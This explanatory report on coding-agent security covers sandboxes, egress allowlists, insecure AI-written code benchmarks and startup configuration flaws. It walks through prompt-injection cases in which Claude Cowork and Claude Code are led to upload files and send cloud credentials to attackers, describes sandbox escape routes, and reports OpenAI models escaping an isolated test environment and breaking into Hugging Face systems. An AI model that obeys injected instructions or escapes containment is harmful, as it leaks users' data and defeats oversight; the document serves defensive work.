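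Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before it displayed the prompt, so hooks in those settings could run before the developer had agreed to anything. Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. The fix in each case was to make Claude Code wait until the developer has accepted the prompt before it parses or executes the project's configuration.

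Rashidi lists two CVEs that appear to be among the three.

| CVE | What could happen before the user agreed | First fixed version | Severity (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code could run code from the project | 1.0.111 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | A project could cause data to leak, including the user's Anthropic API keys | 2.0.65 | 7.5 |

Rashidi classifies the first of these as a race. "Wrong order" seems a better description, at least for the case that Anthropic explains in detail, because the action came before the check every time. An attack did not depend on timing or on anything changing between the check and the use. The distinction affects the repair, since moving the step helped and a lock would not have.

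A sandbox around Claude Code would not have distinguished the faulty startup from a normal one. Claude Code routinely reads settings files in project folders and starts commands, and the record of whether the user has clicked "yes" is in Claude Code's own memory. A sandbox could still have limited which files the command reached.

Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet. The developers of Claude Code had presumably thought hard about untrusted projects, since they had built a prompt for them, but they mistakenly regarded startup as happening before security mattered. Other coding agents have vulnerabilities too. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, the first edition of the hacking contest with a category for coding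 agents. Not all of these were logic bugs; the one in Codex concerned the handling of special characters in input.

### How often AI-written code works but is insecure

The agent in the running example wrote the invoice service itself, so it matters how often agents make such mistakes. The best-designed test of this is probably SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues built from real security fixes in open-source Python projects (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025).

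1. They found a change in which human developers had repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the repair and deleted the vulnerable feature.
3. They had a model write a request for the missing feature that described what it should do, without mentioning the vulnerability.
4. They gave the request and the rest of the project to a coding agent.
5. They ran the project's ordinary tests on the agent's code, and then the security tests from the original repair.

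The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 classes of weakness, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. Zhao and colleagues tried four models in each of three agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in the open-source SWE-agent wrote working code most often, for 57.0% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions contained the vulnerability that the human developers had once introduced.

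One of those solutions concerned passwords in Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. The agent's code returned immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of spending the usual time on a fake check. An attacker could use the difference in response time to learn which usernames exist. The code's answers were all correct, and the leak went through the kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973.

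Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has extended the benchmark and keeps testing new models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* uses 200 tasks from 108 projects. Agents receive a general instruction to follow good security practice, and the company removes solutions that an agent copied from the known fix or remembered from training. Compagna reports that removing these solutions lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4%. The scores also exclude a few tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess.

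The highest score for code that was both working and secure rose from 24.0% in May 2026 to 37.4% by September, when Anthropic's Fable 5.1 held it. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives 36.9% for Fable 5.1 a few days later, without explaining the change, and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table below shows the share of working solutions that failed the security tests, calculated from the numbers of secure and working solutions.

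| Model and agent program | Tested by | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | Endor Labs | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | Endor Labs | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Endor Labs | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Endor Labs | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
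| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Endor Labs | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

On Endor Labs' version of the test, the share of working code that was insecure fell from 86% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 57% for Fable 5.1, a clear improvement. But that share barely changed across the last three rows of the table, and the two models released after Opus 5 improved mainly by writing more code that works.

These percentages would be misleading as estimates for ordinary code. Human developers got every task wrong the first time, so the sample consists of features that invite mistakes. Zhao and colleagues write that users who accept a solution after it passes the functional tests will leave vulnerabilities in the project around 80% of the time. That follows for tasks like these, but probably not for a typical feature request. The security tests may also understate the number of vulnerabilities, because they check for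 only one known vulnerability per task and code that passes may have others.

Kabanov's study of July 2026 found a similar gap. The security company Checkmarx funded the study but says it did not influence the design or conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Kabanov gave four models 200 tasks, partly from SusVibes and partly from an older benchmark of short code snippets. The models' code worked for 83% to 95% of tasks and was also secure for 24% to 36%. Endor Labs measured 14.5% to 24.0% for the same four models. The snippets and Endor Labs' removal of remembered fixes may explain some of the difference.

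Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Telling the models to follow best practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Having a model first write down what an attacker might try raised the share of working and secure code to between 43% and 49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. These steps made the code four to five times as expensive to generate. Zhao and colleagues had less success with hints. Telling the agent which class of weakness a task involved raised its score from 11.8% to 15.1%.

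Veracode, another security company, publishes much higher figures. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% in the summer. In its October test of 18 models, Veracode (2026) found an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The test checks for four kinds of flaw. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, lists them:

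- SQL injection, in which input changes the meaning of a database query (83.7% of solutions passed in October)
- weak cryptography (87.4%)
- cross-site scripting, in which a page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser (18%)
- log injection, in which input forges entries in a log

The first two rates hardly changed between July and October, and cross-site scripting rose only slightly, from 15%, so most of the gain must have come from log injection. None of the four is a logic bug, so a model could score 100% on this test and still omit every ownership check.

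SusVibes includes logic bugs, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Endor Labs reports a separate rate for them. The closest figures are Zhao and colleagues' results for broken access control, the category that would include a missing ownership check. Among the tasks that the models had solved, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote secure code for a third of those in developer tools and none of those in data science or AI software. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for none of those in developer tools, a sixth in data science and half in AI software. Such simple fractions suggest that each group had only a handful of tasks, so we can't use them to rank the models or to compare broken access control with other kinds of flaw.

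Compagna describes three tasks that Fable 5.1 completed securely and every other combination failed. Two were the Home Assistant log and html-sanitizer. The third, in a compiler called Vyper, required the program to copy a list's contents before recording the list's new length. One of the three tasks involved a missing login check, and the other two involved the order of steps. This fits the idea that such bugs are especially hard for models to avoid, but three examples chosen for a company blog are weak evidence.

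Logic bugs are hard to measure separately because testing for one requires knowing the rule it breaks. A scanner can search any program for weak cryptography, but it cannot detect from the code alone that firms are not allowed to read each other's invoices. SusVibes can test for broken rules because the maintainers of each project had already discovered the mistake and written a test for the rule. The invoice service can have no such tests until somebody tells the agent or a reviewer who is allowed to see what.

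## What a sandbox denies to an attacker who is inside it

Suppose the hostile layout has worked and the attacker's code is running inside the invoice service. The attacker can read the service's directory and its three secrets, and can use the database password to access the records of all 200 firms. How much further they get depends on the sandbox.

### Files, processes and the network

Without a sandbox, a program can open any file its user account can open. On an engineer's machine, that usually includes her other projects and the SSH keys she uses to log in to other servers. A container exposes only the directories the operator has mounted in it, while Landlock makes the kernel refuse to open files outside a permitted set. An attacker inside either sandbox can still open the files the service needs, such as customers' scans and layouts.

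An attacker can escape the sandbox through a writable directory if another user or program later runs a file the attacker has put there outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, warns against allowing writes to shell startup files or to folders of executable programs.

Namespaces hide programs outside the sandbox, so the attacker cannot list them, stop them or read their memory. Namespaces do not protect programs in the same sandbox from each other. The operator can also accidentally undo the separation by giving a sandboxed program access to Docker's control socket, which other programs on the machine use to send Docker commands. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the sandboxed program access to the whole host.

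Rules about which network addresses a sandbox can contact work best when something outside the sandbox enforces them. Podala Narasimha starts by denying all inbound and outbound traffic. He then lets an agent look up addresses and contact an internal gateway and one model provider, but he usually gives sandboxes for generated code no outside access. The rules need to cover the host too. gVisor's documentation points out that an attacker doesn't need to escape if the sandbox can contact an exploitable service on the host. Even with these rules, the attacker can still send data to any permitted address.

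### Computing resources and persistence

Control groups cap the processor time and memory that a sandbox can use. Podala Narasimha's example allows one processor core, 1 gigabyte of memory and 512 megabytes of temporary storage. An attacker who controls the invoice service can use all of this, and can also crash the service. Control groups do not limit spending at the model provider, where the attacker could run up a large bill with the service's API key, so the company would need a spending limit there as well.

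If the operator discards the sandbox after each session, as Podala Narasimha recommends, any programs or altered code that the attacker left on its disk disappear.

Anything the attacker changed outside the sandbox remains, and stolen passwords keep working until somebody replaces them. In the invoice service, the hostile layout is probably in the database, so a fresh copy of the service would load it and run the attacker's code again. Anthropic describes a similar problem with agents, whose memory files and mounted folders persist between sessions. Malicious instructions in any of these reach the model again each time the agent starts.

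### gVisor's two layers

The host's kernel enforces most of these limits, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can get past them. gVisor puts two layers between the attacker's code and this kernel.

The first layer is gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, which handles the program's system calls. According to gVisor's documentation, no call passes straight through to the host. For example, when the invoice service opens a file, the Sentry gets the file from a separate helper process. The Sentry's code is independent of Linux, so it is unlikely to have the same bugs, and it omits many specialised features.

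The second layer is there in case an attacker takes over the Sentry. Voznika (2020), in *Containing a Real Vulnerability*, lists its restrictions:

- The Sentry runs under an account with no special privileges.
- Its root directory is read-only and almost empty.
- A seccomp filter allows it a short list of system calls and checks their arguments.
- It cannot start a program, open a file or create a network socket on the host, although some gVisor settings now relax the last two rules.

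Voznika concludes that a compromised Sentry has fewer rights on the host than an ordinary container that nobody has attacked. But it keeps the connections that were already open, including one that can send packets of any form to the network. He acknowledges that this exposes more of the host's kernel than the project's developers would like. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, several containers can share one Sentry, so a flaw in it could let an attacker move between them. gVisor offers little protection against attacks on the processor hardware.

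In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products with their default settings on the same type of server. gVisor's filter allowed 84 system calls, and the filter in E2B, which uses Firecracker, allowed 55. They found no filter on Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. They also picked 14 operating-system features associated with past attacks on kernels and containers, and tested which ones a program in each sandbox could reach.

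| Product | Kind of sandbox | Features within reach (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 |
| E2B | Small virtual machine | 7 |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 |
| Arrakis | Small virtual machine | 12 |

Two of the three virtual machines did no better than the container on this measure. The measure probably understates their protection, because an attacker who can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it, and in a virtual machine the guest's kernel, rather than the host's, may be the one that responds. Still, the virtual machines varied enough to justify checking the particular product and its settings.

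### Kernel flaws that gVisor contained

Voznika's example is CVE-2020-14386, a flaw in how Linux captured network packets. A program could share a region of memory with the kernel and request a gap before each packet. If the gap was large, the kernel miscalculated the packet's position and could write up to 10 bytes outside the region, which an attacker could use to escape from a container. The attack required a special network privilege, which Docker gave to containers by default so that tools such as ping would work.

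gVisor was not vulnerable because the Sentry did not implement this way of capturing packets. It also disabled the underlying type of socket by default. Voznika argues that a similar mistake in the Sentry would probably have been harmless, since its programming language checks the bounds of memory regions, and that the second layer would have held in any case. This is plausible, but the 2020 flaw did not test it.

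A flaw called Copy Fail put many more containers at risk in 2026. It let an ordinary user alter the host's in-memory copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. Containers on the same machine share these copies, so an attacker could use the flaw to escape their container. InfoQ (2026) reports that the security company Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's developers on 23 March and that it became public on 29 April. Two days later, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already circulating.

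Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), a series of security bulletins for Google's Kubernetes service, listed the first patched versions on 4 May. In the five days after disclosure, customers with ordinary containers had to rely on a stopgap, while containers in gVisor were unaffected. Later in May, Google announced two more sets of container-escape flaws, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, and neither affected gVisor. Google develops gVisor, so it is assessing its own product, but the explanation is straightforward. An attacker in gVisor cannot call the vulnerable kernel code directly.

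gVisor offered no protection against the flaws that Google Cloud announced in June, which were in containerd, a program that prepares containers on the host. Containerd processes some of a container's settings before gVisor starts, so a malicious container image could run a command on the host. The attacker needed permission to create containers in the cluster. Somebody who had exploited the invoice service would not normally have that permission, but an agent that manages a cluster might.

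### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products. The last column of the table is for the case where an attacker controls a program inside the sandbox but has not escaped.

| Product | Sandbox | What the attacker could read or damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The files of that session |
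| Claude Code | Process restrictions on the user's machine | Can change the project folder, and can read almost the whole disk by default |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | The folders that the user has mounted |

The claude.ai container puts the least at risk because it has no access to the user's machine. Anthropic is mainly concerned there with protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. The drawbacks are that Claude can't work directly on the user's files and nothing in the container lasts beyond the session.

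Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only in the project folder and sends their network traffic through a proxy that admits approved addresses. But commands can read most of the disk unless the user blocks particular folders. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow a separate permission system. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands without it. Anthropic says administrators can make the commands fail instead.

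Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that does not depend on their approval, a virtual machine. It has its own Linux kernel and can access only the selected folder and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside it. One disadvantage is that security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside.

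Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. It moved the main agent program first, because the whole product had been unusable whenever the machine failed at startup. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the code that Claude runs stays inside. It also moved out the tool servers that users install on their own computers, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there, such as databases. If one of these servers has a remote code execution flaw, the virtual machine will not contain an attack that exploits it.

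### The same flaw in three deployments

Suppose the company runs the invoice service on the workstation of the engineer who looks after it, with the database on another machine. The layout bug and the three secrets are the same in three possible deployments:

1. The service runs under the engineer's account with no sandbox.
2. It runs in a Docker container with default settings, and she has mounted her home directory so that the agent can use her tools and settings.
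3. It runs in a small virtual machine that she replaces every night. The network rules deny outgoing connections except to the database, the model provider and the repository's host.

| What the attacker wants | No sandbox | Container with home directory | Temporary virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service's files and three secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records of all 200 firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
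| The engineer's SSH keys and other projects | Can read and change them | Can read and change them | No |
| Other programs on the workstation | Those under her account | Not directly, but can alter files that they run | No |
| The workstation's kernel | Direct system calls | Direct system calls, with some blocked | Only through a further flaw in the virtual machine's software |
| Other network addresses | Any | Any | Only the three permitted |
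| Processor time and memory | Whatever her account can use | The same, unless she sets limits | The virtual machine's share |
| A foothold that lasts | Yes | Yes, in the home directory | Not on the virtual machine's disk, but changes to the database and repository remain |

The container offers little protection here because the engineer's home directory is mounted inside it. Without exploiting a kernel flaw, an attacker could add a command to her shell startup file, and the command would run outside the container the next time she opened a terminal.

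Most of the third deployment's advantage comes from its settings. A container without the home directory, with the same network rules and nightly replacement, would match it in most rows of the table. The virtual machine itself helps mainly in the kernel row, which matters a lot when a flaw like Copy Fail appears.

The first two rows are the same in all three deployments. The better sandbox does almost nothing for a customer whose invoices are in the database, and mostly protects the engineer and the company's other systems. The attacker could also use the repository token to change the service's source code, and the engineer might then install the altered version herself.

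### What sandboxes cost

gVisor slows file access more than it slows network connections. *Caging the Agents* puts the cost at 20 to 40% for sequential reads, but says this did not noticeably delay its agents. The slowdown could matter more for a service that reads thousands of scanned bills.

Stronger designs reduce performance more. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and the software that enforces the agent's rules in another, so an attacker who takes over the agent's whole machine still cannot change the rules. In the prototype, file operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. The researchers expect this to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks. They ran the prototype on a small development board, so the figures for a large server may differ.

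Memory is a bigger concern for anyone who runs many sandboxes at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One installation of about 160 servers handles roughly 3 million sandboxes a day. A single server can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 small virtual machines, because most of them are idle while the model decides what to do next. DeepSeek uses containers for most software-engineering tasks and virtual machines for security-sensitive ones, so the fourfold difference is only a rough guide to their relative resource use.

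By that measure, 200 separate copies of the invoice service, each in its own virtual machine, would need about a quarter of one such server. These servers are large, with nearly 190 processor cores each, but a quarter of one seems a modest amount of hardware for protecting 200 firms from one another.

### Who uses them

A sandbox can also spare users some permission requests. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. With the sandbox, Claude Code could run more commands without asking, and requests fell by 84%.

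Even so, many people run coding agents without a sandbox. Of the 68 coding-agent users who answered Prasakis's online survey, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51%) had never used one. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis thinks the share of all users who use a sandbox is probably much lower.

The 38% may also be too low. Of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox, 7 said this was because the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If they were using it, the total rises to 33 of 68, or 49%. Because the sample is so small and unrepresentative, the safest conclusion is that working without a sandbox is common even among technical people.

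Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, only 4 complained that sandboxes were slow, while 8 had trouble setting up their tools again, 8 had trouble with network connections, and 7 had trouble sharing files with the host.

The last two complaints are about restrictions that give a sandbox much of its value, and the easy fix is to loosen them, as the engineer did when she mounted her home directory. Prasakis deliberately made some of these compromises in SideKernel, the sandbox he built in response to the survey. SideKernel automatically mounts the user's working folder and blocks outgoing traffic only when the user turns on a switch. An attacker inside it can alter or delete everything in that folder and, if the switch is off, send copies anywhere.

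## The channels a sandbox leaves open

An operator could stop the invoice service from leaking anything by isolating it completely, but then no customer could open an invoice. Even the temporary virtual machine, the strictest of the three deployments above, accepts web requests, stores files and contacts three other addresses. After an exploit, the attacker's code can use all of these openings just as the service can. Anthropic warns Claude Code's users that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can change the code in it.

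Sandboxes also fail from time to time, which is why the host needs its own protection.

### Permitted network addresses

An egress allowlist is the list of outside addresses that a sandboxed program may contact. It works well against an attacker who tries to send data to an unfamiliar address. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt also contained instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks on the model had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as network rules that block the transfer, would have stopped the theft.

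An allowlist offers much less protection against misuse of the addresses on it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list for the cloud version of Codex, with about 70 domains that developers commonly need for downloading software. The list includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, where an attacker can easily open an account and store data. OpenAI also lets operators restrict requests to the methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads, but a read request can still carry some data in its URL.

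A sandboxed program can send data out even by looking up a network address. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends restricting these lookups to designated, trusted servers.

Applying least privilege to the invoice service removes its repository token. But if the repository's host stays on the allowlist, an attacker can use their own token to copy customers' invoices into their own repository. To close this channel, the operator also has to remove the host from the allowlist.

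### The Claude Cowork disclosure

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Its virtual machine could contact only a short list of network addresses. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document could make Cowork send the user's files to a stranger.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and then adds a file from elsewhere that contains hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude follows the instructions and uses the key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The document includes financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asks the user for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but a second test succeeded with Claude Opus 4.5, which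 is better at resisting such instructions.

The sandbox worked as Anthropic had configured it. The virtual machine kept Claude inside the chosen folder. The user's credentials were outside the machine, but the attacker didn't need them because he or she had supplied a key. The proxy let the request through because api.anthropic.com was on its allowlist. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so the proxy had to allow this address. A legitimate upload and the theft would have gone to the same address, and the proxy did not check whose account would receive the file.

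Anthropic closed the gap by running a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its API. Each session has its own token, and the proxy rejects any request that carries a different credential. Hostile instructions might still get Claude to upload a file, but the upload would be tied to the user's session, not the attacker's account. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Without this rule, a permitted server could relay requests to addresses not on the list.

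The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so the theft looked like an ordinary upload by the owner of the key. The proxy shares a machine with the code it restricts, so an attacker who gained full control of that machine might be able to bypass it.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because the entry gives whoever controls the sandboxed program access to every function at that address. Allowing api.anthropic.com meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. The invoice service has the same gap at its model provider. The operator could close it with a credential broker that adds the service's own key and rejects requests carrying any other.

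Anthropic's custom proxy enforced its rule correctly, and a mature product with the same rule would also have let the file through. This makes Anthropic's further conclusion less convincing here: that custom components deserve suspicion, since its own proxy failed while gVisor and the virtual machine software held.

Anthropic presents the episode as a risk it missed, but PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the first detection to October 2025, although it names Claude Code as the product.

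In the meantime, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Simon Willison objected that it was unfair to expect this of people who don't program. His objection seems right, given the users Anthropic had designed Cowork for. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack a "creative workaround".

### Hostnames and contents

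Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only passes it along can read the name of the server but not the request. GitHub's *SSL Bump*, part of the documentation for a firewall that restricts agents, explains that by default an operator can allow github.com but cannot limit an agent to one organisation's repositories there, because the rest of the address is encrypted.

Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies, which may be false. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

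To apply finer rules, a proxy has to decrypt each request, examine it and encrypt it again before sending it on. The table compares four possible rules for the Cowork case. All but the first require decryption.

| Rule | What the proxy checks | Effect on the theft | Side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved hostnames | The name of the server | None | None |
| Read-only methods | Whether the request fetches or sends data | Blocks it | Also blocks prompts to the model |
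| Approved paths | Which function the request uses | Blocks it if file uploads are off the list | Nobody can upload files |
| Session token | Whose credential the request carries | Blocks it | Also blocks lawful use of another Anthropic key |

Decrypting a sandboxed program's traffic slows it down, but the security and compatibility problems are more serious. The program has to trust a certificate that the operator has created, and anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate any encrypted website to that program. GitHub's firewall limits this risk by creating a new key for each session and letting it expire after a day at most. The operator's proxy can also read all the traffic it decrypts, including passwords and customers' data. Programs that accept only a particular certificate from a site stop working, and the firewall cannot inspect HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's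 protocol.

GitHub advises against decrypting traffic on shared infrastructure or when running untrusted code or AI agents, although one of its own examples runs the Copilot agent. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy outside the agent's container for operators who need stronger guarantees than hostnames provide. GitHub is mainly worried about who might obtain the private key, while Anthropic is mainly worried about what the agent might send. An operator who expects hostile code in the sandbox probably has to accept some risk that the key will be exposed, and should keep it on a machine that runs nothing else.

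Decrypting traffic does not make a sandbox more secure without a good rule for filtering the contents. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials but does not filter the contents.

### Shared internal services

A sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture," according to gVisor's documentation. For example, an operator who wants to keep agents off the internet may run an internal server that downloads software packages for them. The sandbox then has no direct internet access, but it can contact a server that does. If this server has an exploitable bug, an attacker in the sandbox can take it over and use its connections. The sandbox won't block the attack, because it permits traffic to the server.

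OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models escaped an isolated test environment through a flaw in an internal package service, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the remedies. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges in its research environment. It also designed new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. It now requires stronger sandboxes for software that handles a model's output, because the model might compromise that software. OpenAI was still introducing these measures in August 2026, and many research workloads remained paused until they met the new standard.

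Another approach is to finish with the shared service before the risky work starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex first runs a setup phase, which can use the network to install packages. The agent then works offline unless the operator has enabled internet access. This suits jobs with predictable needs, but an offline agent that needs another package partway through can't install it.

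Even if the operator splits the invoice service into 200 copies with separate passwords, all the copies still connect to the same database server. The passwords protect the firms from one another only as long as the server enforces them, so a serious flaw in the server could expose every firm's records.

An allowlist can also accidentally give a program access to internal services. The operator approves a domain name, but whoever controls that name chooses its numerical address and can point it at a machine on the operator's network. Codex refuses local and private addresses by default, even when the name is on the list. Claude Code refuses names that lead only to the user's machine or to the special address where cloud servers obtain their settings, but it allows other private addresses so that company intranets work. Versions before 2.1.284 did not make this check. OpenAI says Codex's check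 reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends additional network controls wherever an attacker might manipulate address lookups.

### Sockets to privileged local programs

A Unix socket is a connection point through which programs on one machine exchange requests. It often appears as a file, so an operator who shares a folder with a sandbox can pass a socket in with it. The program on the other end runs outside the sandbox with its own privileges. If it carries out every request it receives, code inside the sandbox can use those privileges, which makes the program a confused deputy. Docker's control socket, described above, is the best-known example.

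Other local connections have the same problem. On macOS, applications can control one another with messages called Apple Events. Claude Code blocks these by default because a sandboxed command could use them to launch applications outside the sandbox. It also normally stops commands from connecting to services on the user's machine. A Mac user can lift that restriction for all these services at once, including any that require no password because their developers expected only local users.

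Sockets should stay closed unless there is a specific need to open one. Codex closes them all except those the user lists, and the setting that opens every socket has "dangerously" in its name. Claude Code on Linux can block Unix sockets only with an optional filter, so administrators should check that it is installed.

A socket can also make a sandbox tighter if the program behind it does very little. Anthropic describes a container with no network connection, only a socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy can apply the allowlist, add credentials and record the traffic. An attacker in the container can still send requests to the proxy, but the proxy will forward only those its rules permit.

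Users may bypass these protections to get their work done. Docker commands do not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot use its proxy. Anthropic suggests running both outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. It warns that a broad exception for Docker covers everything Docker can do, and that Claude may be able to edit the files that determine what Docker runs.

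### Files that outside software trusts

The escape through writable files described above can work even within the service's own directory. Suppose the engineer schedules a nightly backup of the invoice service and keeps the script in that directory. An attacker inside the sandbox is allowed to write there, so they can change the script, which runs that night under the engineer's account.

Coding agents work among many such files. Besides hooks, a project can contain standing instructions for the model and commands that start tool servers. Some of this runs outside the sandbox. The files are also copied with the project, so one altered configuration file can affect everyone who downloads the project.

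NVIDIA treats two write restrictions as mandatory:

- The operating system must block writes outside the agent's workspace. For sensitive files such as shell start-up scripts, company policy should hold even if the user approves the change. For other files, the user may approve individual writes.
- The agent must not change its own configuration files or extensions, even inside the workspace. The user has to edit these by hand, and the software should not offer an approval button.

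NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the restrictions because an agent program can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor the command's subprocesses. It also says approvals should never carry over to later actions. If a user allows a harmless change to a start-up script, an attacker could later use the saved approval to add a command to the script.

Claude Code and Codex both follow part of this advice. Codex makes three folders read-only inside a writable workspace, including those that hold its own settings and the project's version-control data. Claude Code's sandbox protects a longer list, which includes Claude Code's own settings and extensions, shell start-up files, editor settings and the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Users cannot exempt individual files from this list.

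The protection sometimes interferes with ordinary work. Merging two versions of a project fails if Git has to replace a protected file, and Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the write goes ahead. NVIDIA wants to rule out this kind of approval. Administrators can disable these reruns, but developers then have to run the Git command themselves.

Write protection does not help if the project already contained the hostile configuration when the user downloaded it, so NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the whole development program and everything it starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not do this, so the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

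A list of protected files can't include the program the agent is supposed to write, so the engineer might still run an altered version of the invoice service on her workstation. Anthropic suggests an overlay filesystem, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer until somebody inspects them and decides whether to apply them. The engineer can then catch the alteration if she reads the code carefully enough to recognise it.

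## Keeping secrets out of a compromised application's reach

An API key is short, so an attacker inside the invoice service can easily get one out through any of these channels. The attacker's code could also print the key on an invoice page for the attacker to copy from a browser, and the egress allowlist would not stop this.

Most keys of this kind are bearer secrets, meaning that a system grants access to whoever presents one. An attacker who has copied the repository token can use it from their own computer, where the sandbox's rules don't apply. Even if the engineer deletes the sandbox and starts a clean one, the attacker can still change the source code. The damage can extend to everything the stolen secrets open, even though nobody has escaped from the sandbox. A stolen database password is less useful if the database accepts connections only from the company's network, but the model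 provider and the repository's host normally accept requests from anywhere.

The use of a stolen credential is also hard to notice. Microsoft says that AI services in its cloud legitimately request credentials, so a request from an attacker's code looks routine in the logs. One compromised service can yield several credentials at once. Microsoft also says that 51% of the workload identities (accounts that belong to programs) observed in production were completely inactive. Operators could presumably delete many of those with little disruption.

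### The credentials file in Anthropic's exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an e-mail asked an employee, as a colleague might, to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt told Claude Code to encode the contents of the employee's Amazon credentials file and then send them out. The theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, but this rate is for one well-made prompt, so we can't infer from it how often such prompts succeed in general.

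Anthropic says that either a network rule blocking the transfer or a file rule keeping Claude Code out of the credentials folder would have stopped the theft. The file rule seems more dependable, because a program can't leak a file it can't read, while a network rule has to cover every route out. But users have to set up the file rule themselves, since Claude Code's sandbox doesn't block access to the folder by default.

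A file rule can protect only secrets that the program doesn't need. The invoice service needs some way to pay the model provider in order to read scanned bills.

### Five ways to supply a secret

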